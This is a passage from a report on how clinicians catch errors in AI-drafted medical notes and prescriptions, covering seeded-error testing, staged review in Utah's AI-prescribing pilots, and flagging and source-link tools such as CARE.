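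Everett and colleagues also noticed that the physician's answers could anchor the AI. When it received those answers along with the case, with instructions to ignore them, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants two separate judgements should therefore have the model write its draft before it receives the clinician's answers.

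### What blinding could look like for a draft

Writing a full reply first would defeat the purpose of the draft, but writing a short note first might keep most of the benefit of answering first. The clinician could read a patient's message and enter one line, such as "needs to be seen today", before the software shows the draft. For a visit note, the clinician could list the diagnosis, any medication change with the dose, allergies and the follow-up plan as soon as the patient leaves.

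The list should help most with the errors that are hardest to catch by reading. A missing allergy stands out beside a list that includes it. A physician who has already written that a child may have ketoacidosis is less likely to approve a reply about a stomach bug. The list also preserves what the clinician remembers of the visit, which matters if the review happens hours later. It won't help with an error the clinician shares, such as not recognising the ketoacidosis, or with an invented detail that isn't on the list.

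When the list and the draft differ, the clinician should check the source, since either could be wrong. Otherwise the list may lead clinicians to overrule a correct draft, as the first answers did for the veterinary radiologists. Reviewers also seem to catch more errors when they are told which items to check. In one study that ECRI summarises, a second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that didn't mention identity, and 80% with one that included verifying it.

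In an invented example, 40% of the errors concern items on the list, and making the list raises the detection rate for those errors from 33% to 70% while leaving the rest at 33%. The overall detection rate would then be 48%, about what adding a second reviewer would achieve if the two reviewers' misses were as correlated as in most of the radiology studies.

The list would take much less time than a second reviewer. In the Seoul study, editing a draft took 32 seconds, 37.5 seconds less than writing a note by hand. A list that takes 15 seconds would use up 40% of that saving, while a second reviewer who takes another 32 seconds would use up 85%. A colleague who has never met the patient would probably need longer. In radiology, Geijer and Geijer cite an estimate that double-reading a third of all examinations took up 20–25% of working hours.

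In the notes Fox and colleagues audited, a first reviewer who caught a third of the errors would miss about 0.31 per note. If the two reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.4, an equally good second reviewer would catch one more error in every 16 notes. At 32 seconds per note, that is about eight and a half minutes of reading for each extra error caught. This is worthwhile for a tenfold overdose but not for a misspelt name, so second reviews make most sense for documents where errors are common or dangerous, such as discharge summaries with several changes of medication.

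A second reviewer is also more useful when they have different evidence from the first. Two clinicians who see only the draft tend to miss the same plausible errors. A pharmacist with the medication list may spot a wrong dose that looked normal to both of them. Patients could also help, since they usually know whether they are allergic to aspirin, though they can't be expected to notice a wrong dose.

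The trials above used images, medicines and written cases instead of AI drafts, so all of this is extrapolation. If a list fails, it will most likely fail the way nurses' double checks did. Busy clinicians might enter the same stock phrase every time, or open the draft first and copy the list from it. Software could prevent the copying by hiding the draft until the list is complete, but it can't make clinicians think about the patient while they fill in the list.

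## Seeded errors as a test and as practice

A hospital that adds a second reviewer, or asks clinicians to list the main facts before they open a draft, can't tell from its ordinary records whether clinicians now catch more errors. Those records contain the errors clinicians corrected but not the ones they missed. One way to find out is to plant errors deliberately and count how many the clinicians catch. These seeded errors can also serve as practice, because they make errors less rare and give reviewers feedback they would otherwise never get. A few dozen a month may be enough to measure a clinic's detection rate but far too few to change what its reviewers expect to find.

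### Projected weapons at airports

Airports have long used seeding to test the officers who inspect X-ray images of luggage. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, the officer examines the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

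In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 officers and almost 1.2 million projections. They compared the officers' projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Officers whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item.

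This is good evidence that projections test a relevant skill, although an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another. The scores are less useful for estimating how many real weapons get through. Officers found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projections. If a team finds 90% of projections and 79% of real items, it misses about twice as many real items as you would expect from its score.

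It is less clear whether projection makes officers better at finding real weapons. The average score at this airport rose over the four years, but training, experience, better hiring or familiarity with the stored images could explain the rise. The study had no comparison group of officers who worked without projections.

The feedback may also do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see weapons only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. A clinician who questions a dose and learns that it isn't a seeded error could likewise assume that the dose is correct. Software for drafts should therefore reveal seeded errors after sign-off, but never indicate that a draft contains no seeded errors.

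### Whether seeding keeps reviewers alert

Real bombs are so rare that adding weapons to 3% of bags makes officers see a weapon far more often. Errors in AI drafts are already much more common. If each draft had 30 statements and 2% of all statements were wrong, seeding one error in every 50 drafts would raise that share to only 2.07%.

The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of how much seeding would make a difference. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, who treats a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, catches 58% of errors when 2% of statements are wrong. At 4%, the same reviewer catches 71%. But to reach 4%, the hospital would have to plant as many errors as the AI makes, and the reviewer would question about twice as many correct statements.

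Seeding makes more sense as practice for rare, dangerous errors. If a clinician normally sees one tenfold overdose a year, adding one seeded overdose a month would make such errors 13 times as common with little extra work. In the mobile phone game with X-rayed luggage, players were worst at finding the rarest items even though they regularly found others, so practice with common errors may not help much with rare ones.

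Short bursts of practice with seeded errors may work better than spreading the errors thinly over ordinary work. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. One method that worked was interrupting the search with brief periods in which targets were common and people got feedback after each trial. When they went back to searching for rare targets without feedback, they remained more willing to report one.

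Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifts people's criterion more when they get feedback. This is compatible with the benefit of bursts, because feedback during a long run of clean cases teaches people not to expect errors, while feedback during a burst of errors teaches them to expect them. The bursts changed how readily people reported a target, so bursts probably won't help a clinician who can't recognise the error. It is also uncertain how long the benefit would last over a working week.

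A clinic could try this with ten practice drafts every Monday, half of them containing errors, and show the answer after each one. Physicians in the Seoul study took 32 seconds per draft, so at that pace ten drafts would take a little over five minutes, plus the time to read the answers. The practice drafts would never enter a patient's record, so their errors couldn't harm anyone.

### Seeding in health care

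In the 1990s, Facchinetti, Campbell and colleagues planted dispensing errors in hospital pharmacy work to measure how well pharmacists' checks caught them. *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* (2013) tested 57 pharmacies with nine medication records for invented patients, into which an expert panel had put 40 prescribing errors. The study assessed separately whether staff detected an error and whether they handled it correctly. This distinction matters for AI drafts too, because a clinician may notice a wrong dose and replace it with another wrong one.

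The Dutch records averaged about 4.5 errors each, probably far more than an ordinary prescription record. Putting many errors in one record saves effort, but staff who find one may start looking for more. A hospital that wants to know how well its clinicians catch errors in ordinary drafts should plant at most one error per draft.

In the Boston mammography study, researchers seeded routine work with known cancers and counted how many the radiologists missed. Researchers have planted errors in AI drafts mostly in simulations such as Biro's, where participants knew that no real patient would receive their replies.

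### Estimating how many errors escape

A seeded test can provide an estimate of the real errors that reviewers missed:

estimated detection rate = seeded errors caught / seeded errors planted

estimated real errors = real errors caught / estimated detection rate

Suppose a clinic plants 50 errors in a month and its clinicians catch 20. The detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. If the clinicians also corrected 30 real errors that month, then at that rate about 75 existed and 45 escaped. From the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, the number that escaped could be anywhere from about 26 to 79. Someone also has to review the edits to identify which ones corrected real errors, since most edits only change the style or add detail.

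The calculation assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to find. If they aren't, the same 30 corrections can mean very different things:

| True detection rate for real errors | Real errors in the drafts | Real errors that escaped | Estimate from the seeded errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| 40% | 75 | 45 | 45 |
| 25% | 120 | 90 | 45 |

Seeded errors will probably be too easy to catch more often than too hard. People who invent errors tend to think of ones they would notice themselves, such as the wrong side of the body or an absurd dose. Reusing real errors found in an audit is better, but audits miss errors too, so the seeded set will still lack the subtlest ones.

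The mix of errors also affects the estimate. Suppose the 50 seeded errors include 25 obvious ones, of which clinicians catch 20, and 25 subtle ones, of which they catch 5. The overall detection rate is 50%, so 30 corrected real errors would imply a total of 60. But if 16 of the 30 were obvious and 14 were subtle, separate calculations give 20 obvious errors and 70 subtle ones. The total is then 90, which means clinicians missed 60 errors rather than 30. A clinic should therefore calculate a rate for each type of error, though it will need more seeded errors to estimate those rates precisely.

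### Estimating from two readers instead

A clinic can avoid planting errors by having two people independently review the same drafts. Suppose Anna finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, with 12 errors on both lists. Ben found 12 of Anna's 30, or 40%. If he is equally likely to find the errors Anna missed, his 24 errors are 40% of the total, so the drafts contain 60. In general, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reader found and m is the number both found,

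N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Ecologists use this formula to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. In this example, Anna and Ben found 42 different errors between them and missed an estimated 18 others. With only 12 shared errors, the estimate is imprecise, and the true total could easily be 50 or 80.

A more serious problem is that the formula requires independent misses. When some errors are hard for everyone, two readers tend to find the same easy ones. Their lists overlap more, and the large overlap makes it look as if few errors remain. The table shows what happens with 100 errors and two readers who each find a third of them:

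| Correlation between the readers' misses | Errors both find | Estimated total | Estimated errors missed by both | Actual errors missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11 | 100 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 71 | 20 | 49 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 56 | 9 | 53 |

A correlation of 0.4 is in the range that most double-reading studies in radiology imply. At that level, the clinic would estimate that about 9 errors had escaped when 53 had. The estimate would also be too low if Ben saw Anna's corrections first, because he would copy some of them. It could be too high if Anna concentrated on medication and Ben on the history, because their lists would then hardly overlap.

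Seeding avoids this problem as long as the seeded errors are as varied and as hard to catch as the real ones. The two-reader method doesn't depend on artificial errors, but it underestimates the number of missed errors most when reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Its estimate is more useful as a minimum, because the real number is probably higher.

### Planting errors without harming anyone

The most obvious risk of seeding errors is that a clinician may miss one and it reaches a patient. Relying on the clinician to catch it would be reckless, since errors are seeded precisely because clinicians miss them, so the software has to intercept it. The software would keep the original wording in a separate log and briefly hold the signed text. If the seeded error was still there, the software would restore the original wording, show the clinician the missed error and request a new signature.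 If this check failed for any reason, the document would stay unsent until a person had dealt with it.

Intercepting seeded errors at sign-off doesn't prevent every harm, because a clinician may act on a draft before signing it. A false penicillin allergy, for example, might lead them to change a prescription immediately. Errors that could affect care within minutes therefore belong in practice drafts or in messages from invented patients. Invented patients can work, as they did in the Dutch pharmacies, but they don't suit visit notes, because clinicians know whom they saw that day.

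Seeding errors for measurement takes little time. A clinic that plants 50 errors a month in messages from invented patients would spend about 27 minutes on them, at 32 seconds each. Planting errors in real drafts would take less time, because clinicians have to read those drafts anyway. Seeding enough errors to keep everyone alert would take far more time.

Clinicians may resent being tricked, and keeping the test secret would make this worse once they found out. The officers in Buser and colleagues' study knew that projections were used to monitor their performance. A hospital can likewise tell its staff that some drafts contain planted errors without saying which. Knowing this may make them read more carefully, so a hospital that seeds for only one month could overestimate its detection rate for the rest of the year. Continuous seeding at a low rate should give a more accurate figure. Revealing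 each error after sign-off would stop clinicians from blaming the drafting model for mistakes it didn't make. Too much distrust is also harmful, so the hospital should check whether clinicians start "correcting" statements that were right.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could make the method less effective. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, officers considered about a third of the images unrealistic. A hospital could test its seeded errors by mixing them with real ones from an audit and asking clinicians to tell them apart. If clinicians do clearly better than chance, the seeded errors need to be more realistic. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, and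 Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest ones when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

The airport data are a strong argument against using the results to rank or punish individual clinicians. A score's reliability is the share of the differences between people that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that it took an average of 125 projections per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for an individual, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections. By the last six months of the study, when most officers scored highly and so differed less, it took 324. More than 80% of the officers had seen fewer than that.

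Reliability changes with the number of tests in a predictable way. If r is the reliability of one set of tests, then a set k times as large has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If ten clinicians each sign 20 drafts a day and the clinic seeds an error in one draft in 100, it will have 50 results after 25 working days. That is enough for a rough overall detection rate, but each clinician will have only five results. If the airport figures applied here, the reliability of a clinician's score would be about 0.09, so more than 90% of the variation between clinicians' scores would be noise. Reliability would be higher if clinicians differ from each other more than airport officers do, but five results would still be a poor basis for disciplining anyone. Clinicians who feared punishment might also question everything, which would raise their scores but waste a lot of time.

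### When less review is justified

A detection rate is also useful for deciding when clinicians can safely review less. Utah has to make that decision in a pilot, running until 5 October 2027, with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes topical acne treatments to adults. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

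A draft law that Utah published in November 2026 would treat these stages very differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. An AI that prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, such as the one Nolla already has. The draft also excludes review by clinicians who are too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess each output properly. A low detection rate for seeded errors would be good evidence that this exclusion applies to a clinician.

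Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has similar stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. Counting by drug class is the better rule, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how the AI will do with antidepressants.

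Doctors have objected even to these stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. According to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026), the board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires clinical reassessment. In November, a practitioner was still authorising every request.

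The company behind Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging, but agreement doesn't show that the recommendations were right. If the clinicians saw the recommendation before making up their own minds, some may have agreed because of anchoring. If they caught only a third of the AI's errors, and disagreed only when it was wrong, a 4% disagreement rate would imply an error rate of 12%. If they disagreed mostly over matters of taste, the error rate could be well below 4%. A better test would have physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, then have someone else judge the disagreements.

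A clean record during the first stage would also leave a lot of uncertainty. The table gives the highest error rate that is compatible with finding no errors at all, at 95% confidence:

| Prescriptions reviewed without finding an error | If reviewers catch every error | If they catch a third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

An error rate of 3% may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a cream that doesn't work, but not if the errors could include giving a topical retinoid to someone who has reported a pregnancy. The state should therefore set a limit for serious errors before the pilot starts, and reduce review only when the upper bound on their rate is below that limit. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who asks whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a tool that detects sepsis and says nobody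 knows. The standard for acne should at least be more lenient, because most mistakes do less harm.

If physicians correct real errors in three of 100 prescriptions during the first stage, ending prior approval would let through about three more errors per 100 patients, whatever the detection rate is. If they correct none, prior approval isn't achieving much, either because the AI is very accurate or because the physicians are missing its errors. Seeded errors can show which. If physicians catch 40 of 50 seeded errors and find no real ones in 100 prescriptions, the AI's error rate is probably below 4%. If they catch only 10 of 50, it could be as high as 15%, and the state should improve the review or the AI before letting the AI prescribe alone.

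The later stages need evidence too, because the AI or its patients may change. A new version of the model or a new drug on the list should restart the count. The weekly sample also has to be large enough to reveal a problem. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong, physicians who catch every error would take five or six weeks on average to find the first one, and physicians who catch a third of errors would take about 15. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, provides for state-vetted outside auditors, who could set the sample size and run a seeded test.

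Seeding is easier at this stage than in ordinary sign-off because the physician is reviewing past decisions, so an invented case carries no risk of a patient receiving the wrong treatment. Adding two faulty cases to the 20 real ones each week would put an error in about one case in ten, which should help keep the physician alert. After six months, the auditors would also have about 50 results from which to estimate the detection rate.

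## Flags, source links and machine checkers

A hospital can use a seeded test to measure how many errors its clinicians miss, but not to find the real errors. Software can help find them by marking doubtful sentences in a draft, listing facts the draft may have left out, or linking each sentence to its source. This could raise the detection rate without a second reviewer, but it could also lower the rate if clinicians stop reading whatever the software hasn't marked.

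### How CARE decides what to mark

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a program that compares AI summaries of medical text with their source. It marks summary sentences that the source may not support, and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out.

OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini rates how well the source supports each summary sentence, how important each source sentence is, and how well the summary covers it. The model gives every rating five times, scoring 1, 0.5 or 0 each time, and CARE averages the five scores.

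In one example, a man with heart failure saw his doctor after an emergency visit. The summary included an instruction to monitor his blood pressure and report changes, which the doctor never gave. CARE flagged that sentence because its support score was 0.10, below the threshold of 0.70. The doctor had also remarked that the man had no vision problems after his cataract surgery. That remark scored 0.5 for importance and 0 for coverage, and CARE flagged it as a likely omission. CARE flagged 6 of the 33 summary sentences and 6 of the 38 conversation turns, and 2 of the 6 flags in each group were real errors.

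The thresholds come from documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, has already labelled the errors. For unsupported statements, the researchers accepted a 15% risk that a document contains at least one that CARE hasn't flagged. Suppose that at some threshold, k of n labelled documents contain an unflagged error. CARE uses the threshold that produces the fewest flags while

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

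Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next, unseen document as having an unflagged error, which keeps the estimate cautious. With 350 labelled documents, k can be at most 51.

CARE needs two thresholds for omissions because it marks a source sentence only if the sentence is important enough and the summary covers it poorly enough. The researchers test up to 441 pairs of thresholds, from the most permissive to the strictest, in a fixed order and stop at the first pair that fails. A pair passes if there is strong evidence that it leaves at most 15% of omissions unmarked on average. They then use the passing pair that marks the fewest sentences. When they instead calibrated importance alone and added an untested coverage threshold, CARE left between 19% and 50% of omissions unmarked, above the 15% limit.

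### What the guarantee promises

CARE's first guarantee is that, on average, no more than 15% of documents will contain an unsupported statement that it didn't flag. In tests on five collections of text, the share was 6% to 13%. The second guarantee, which holds with 95% confidence, is that CARE will leave no more than 15% of omissions unmarked on average. In the tests, it left 2% to 10% unmarked.

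These are averages over many documents, so a particular patient's summary can be much worse. In the collections of long documents, between 56% and 94% of documents had at least one unmarked omission. The guarantees also hold only for documents similar to the labelled ones. When the researchers set the threshold on short hospital records and applied it to long ones, 17.5% of documents had an unflagged error. A hospital that adopts the tool therefore has to label its own examples first.

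GPT-5's labels also determined what counted as an error. When two clinicians labelled a small sample themselves, CARE had flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported. The clinicians disagreed more about omissions. In summaries of doctor–patient conversations, CARE missed 7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's.

The guarantee doesn't limit how much the clinician has to read. To keep its promise about omissions, CARE had to mark a large share of the longer sources:

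| Source of the summary | Sentences in the source | Sentences marked as possible omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology findings | 8 | 2 (26%) |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 15 (29%) |
| Hospital-stay records | 115 | 71 (62%) |
| Notes behind discharge summaries | 359 | 236 (66%) |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 (72%) |

For the discharge summaries, CARE found 91% of the omissions by marking 66% of the chart's sentences. Marking 66% at random would find 66% of the omissions, so the scores are informative. But a clinician who has to read 236 marked sentences might as well read the whole chart. Flags on the summary itself are much less of a burden because they cover 8% to 24% of its sentences.

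### What clinicians did with the marks

In a preliminary trial, three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed 25 documents each. They could see CARE's marks in 37 of the 75 reviews. The clinicians highlighted important content missing from the summary and then edited the summary.

Coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% without the marks to 79.0% with them, and reviews took no longer. However, this measure counts an omission as covered if CARE marked it, even if the clinician ignored the mark. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance. The published figures are enough to work out what happened to all the omissions in the reviews with marks:

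| Who found the omission | Share of omissions |
| --- | --- |
| CARE and the clinician | 38.0% |
| CARE only | 18.7% |
| The clinician only | 22.3% |
| Neither | 21.0% |

Clinicians did not highlight about a third of the omissions that CARE had marked. They may have overlooked the marks or considered the content unimportant, but they may also have seen no point in highlighting a sentence that was already marked. The share they noticed is therefore between 60% and 79%.

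The flags showed clinicians more omissions but didn't measurably improve the summaries they signed. According to a GPT-5 check of 70 final summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without CARE. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of unsupported sentences with CARE and 47% without it, but the flags don't explain this difference, because clinicians changed 51% of the flagged sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones.

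False alarms may be one reason. Each review had about 25 omission marks, and only 17.7% of them matched an omission on GPT-5's list. The clinicians' own highlights matched even less often, at 15.2%, so their views of what belongs in a summary often differed from GPT-5's list. RAEC, the checker for portal messages, had a similar problem, since fewer than half of its error codes were right.

The differences between the three clinicians were also larger than the tool's effect on any of them. Without marks, they found 70%, 63% and 20% of omissions. They spent over 11 minutes on each review, so the trial provides little evidence about hurried clinicians.

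### Why machine judges overlook omissions

Many automated checks are simpler than CARE and use one language model to read the transcript and the note, then give a verdict or a score. In August 2026 Fox and colleagues published a benchmark for such checks. It contains 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202.

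The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a judge gives the complete note a higher score than its flawed copy, with a tie counting as half a success. Guessing gives 0.50. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

A hospital has no correct copy to compare with, so the judge has to assess each note on its own. The version with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, no better than chance. Two versions that answered yes or no flagged 40–42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete ones.

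This is probably because a missing fact, unlike an invented one, leaves nothing in the note for the judge to look up. Telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it eight times and having software rewrite its instructions all failed to produce a usable detector. Giving one judge more room to reason raised its paired score from 0.57 to 0.67, but it was still far better at finding added content than omissions.

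### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues succeeded by replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with many small ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Their pipeline first lists the important facts in the transcript without access to the note. It then removes weak or duplicate items, grades the rest by severity and checks whether each one is in the note.

Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts, but still asking for one overall score, raised its paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.79. An overall score hardly changes when one fact out of about 38 is missing. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, which is too small a gap for a useful cut-off.

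The pipeline therefore flags a note if any critical fact is missing. On the benchmark, it caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single long prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. The prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the pipeline 45 cents, but the prompt returns only a score. The pipeline names the missing fact, so a clinician can check it without rereading the whole note.

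Both methods miss most facts that are left out of their proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of 57 such omissions, and the prompt caught 4.

Results were weaker on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. Real notes leave out many facts, so both methods flagged far more of them. In the underlying audit, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. At that rate, 1,000 notes would produce roughly the following:

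| Method | Notes with an omission caught (of 154) | Complete notes flagged (of 846) | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline, benchmark setting | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Single prompt, benchmark setting | 131 | 374 | 26% |
| Single prompt, threshold reset for real notes | 50 | 44 | 53% |

The false alarm figures are probably too high, because the audit's strict panel had cleared notes with gaps that some clinicians would want to fill. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it named the right fact in 34 of 45 cases. That helps a clinician who sees the flag, but at a tolerable false alarm rate the pipeline would miss about two thirds of the notes with an omission.

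### Links from the draft to its source

A source link makes a sentence easier to check, whether or not software has flagged it. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed people an AI summary beside the medical note it came from. When readers hovered over a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note lit up. Twenty people, most of them from a patient and family council, answered questions about summaries with real hallucinations. They got 28 of 40 answers right (70%) with the links and 5 of 40 (12.5%) without them.

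This is a very large effect for such a simple tool, but the questions steered readers towards the contradictions. Clinicians signing off a draft have no such questions to point them to the incorrect sentence. The source notes were also short, typically about 300 words.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a similar design with 46 doctors and medical students, who could click any summary sentence to see its source. They rated its usability at 86 out of 100, but the study didn't measure whether they caught errors. Participants liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or surprising. A plausible error doesn't look surprising, so they might never check it.

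The links can also be misleading. In *Traceable Text*, 12 of 159 links were wrong and another 18 didn't quite match in meaning. Parambath and colleagues' software links each draft sentence to the most similar one in the source and classes it as "verified" if the similarity is high enough. A sentence that gives a dose as 50 mg may be very similar to one that gives it as 5 mg, so similarity is poor evidence that the source supports the draft.

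Source links make each check faster but don't reduce the number of checks. In a pilot reported in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who relied on linked summaries often finished chart reviews faster without losing accuracy. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), charts beside the draft text helped three physicians check it section by section, but they saved no time because they still had to verify everything.

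Most source links start from a sentence in the draft, so they don't help reviewers find omissions, which *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes as harder to detect than hallucinations. *Traceable Text* partly addresses this by letting readers hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers, so omitted passages stay unhighlighted. But Kambhamettu and colleagues tested hallucinations, not omissions.

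For a visit note, the link would have to lead to the recording or transcript. None of these studies tested such links, but one could have helped in the chest-pain consultation where the scribe invented an aspirin allergy. The clinician could have clicked on the allergy and found that the answer on the recording was inaudible. This works only if the organisation keeps the recording until after sign-off.

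### Withholding doubtful output

Software can also hide its doubtful output instead of flagging it, which researchers call selective prediction. The usual assumption is that clinicians then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 American clinicians to make treatment decisions for written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have any combination of them.

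For one group, the researchers hid the predictions they knew to be wrong, plus a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions for which they hid the prediction or would have hidden it:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
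| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy and eliminated the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians still failed to give 42% of needed treatments, as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. Diagnoses followed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that clinicians took the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or gave more weight to the conditions that had a score. A real system would probably do worse, since it couldn't reliably detect which of its predictions were wrong.

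The same could happen with a draft. If a scribe leaves the allergy section blank because the answer was unclear, a clinician may assume the patient has no allergies. "Allergies discussed, answer inaudible" would be safer, because the clinician would know what to ask.

### Whether reviewers neglect unflagged text

An unflagged sentence can give the same false reassurance. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting uncertain text, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. The method's uncertainty scores are lowest for hallucinations that a model repeats every time, so the most confident errors would go unmarked.

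The best evidence that people take the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no error comes from prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students enter prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each case contained one harmful prescribing error. The students missed 49.1% of the errors when the system had no alerts, 8.3% when it correctly alerted them, and 77.8% when it should have alerted them but didn't. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system.

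These figures imply that alerts have to catch a certain share of errors before they do more good than harm. If a tool flags a share s of errors, the overall miss rate is

s × 8.3% + (1 − s) × 77.8%

The miss rate falls below 49.1% only if the tool flags more than 41% of errors. A tool that flagged a third of errors would raise the miss rate to 55%, and one that flagged 88% would cut it to 17%. By this standard, CARE's flags on unsupported statements would be well worth having, but Fox and colleagues' omission checkers could make review worse when set to a tolerable false alarm rate.

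The real break-even point may be lower. In Lyell's experiment, every case with a missing alert also had a false alert about another drug, which may have distracted the students. Clinicians who learn that a tool catches only a third of errors may also rely on it less.

CARE's trial, by contrast, showed no sign that the marks led clinicians to neglect unmarked omissions. Clinicians who saw the marks found 51% of the omissions that CARE had not marked (22.3 of 43.3 percentage points), almost exactly the 50.4% that clinicians found without the tool. But these clinicians had helped with the research, their task was to look for omissions, and they had plenty of time.

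Professional translators' work is closer to clinical sign-off, because they edit a machine's draft beside its source. In *QE4PE* (2025), 42 translators corrected machine translations with or without highlights on suspected errors. Those with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted. With highlights, the Italian translators made more than twice as many edits, while the Dutch translators made a third fewer and concentrated on the highlighted words. Highlights can therefore help people correct serious errors, but they can also lead some people to leave more of the unhighlighted text unchanged.

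Marking uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight hard medical questions, and half the answers were wrong. People who saw uncertainty marked word by word agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no marks. Those who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning opened fewer of the links provided and did fewer web searches. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

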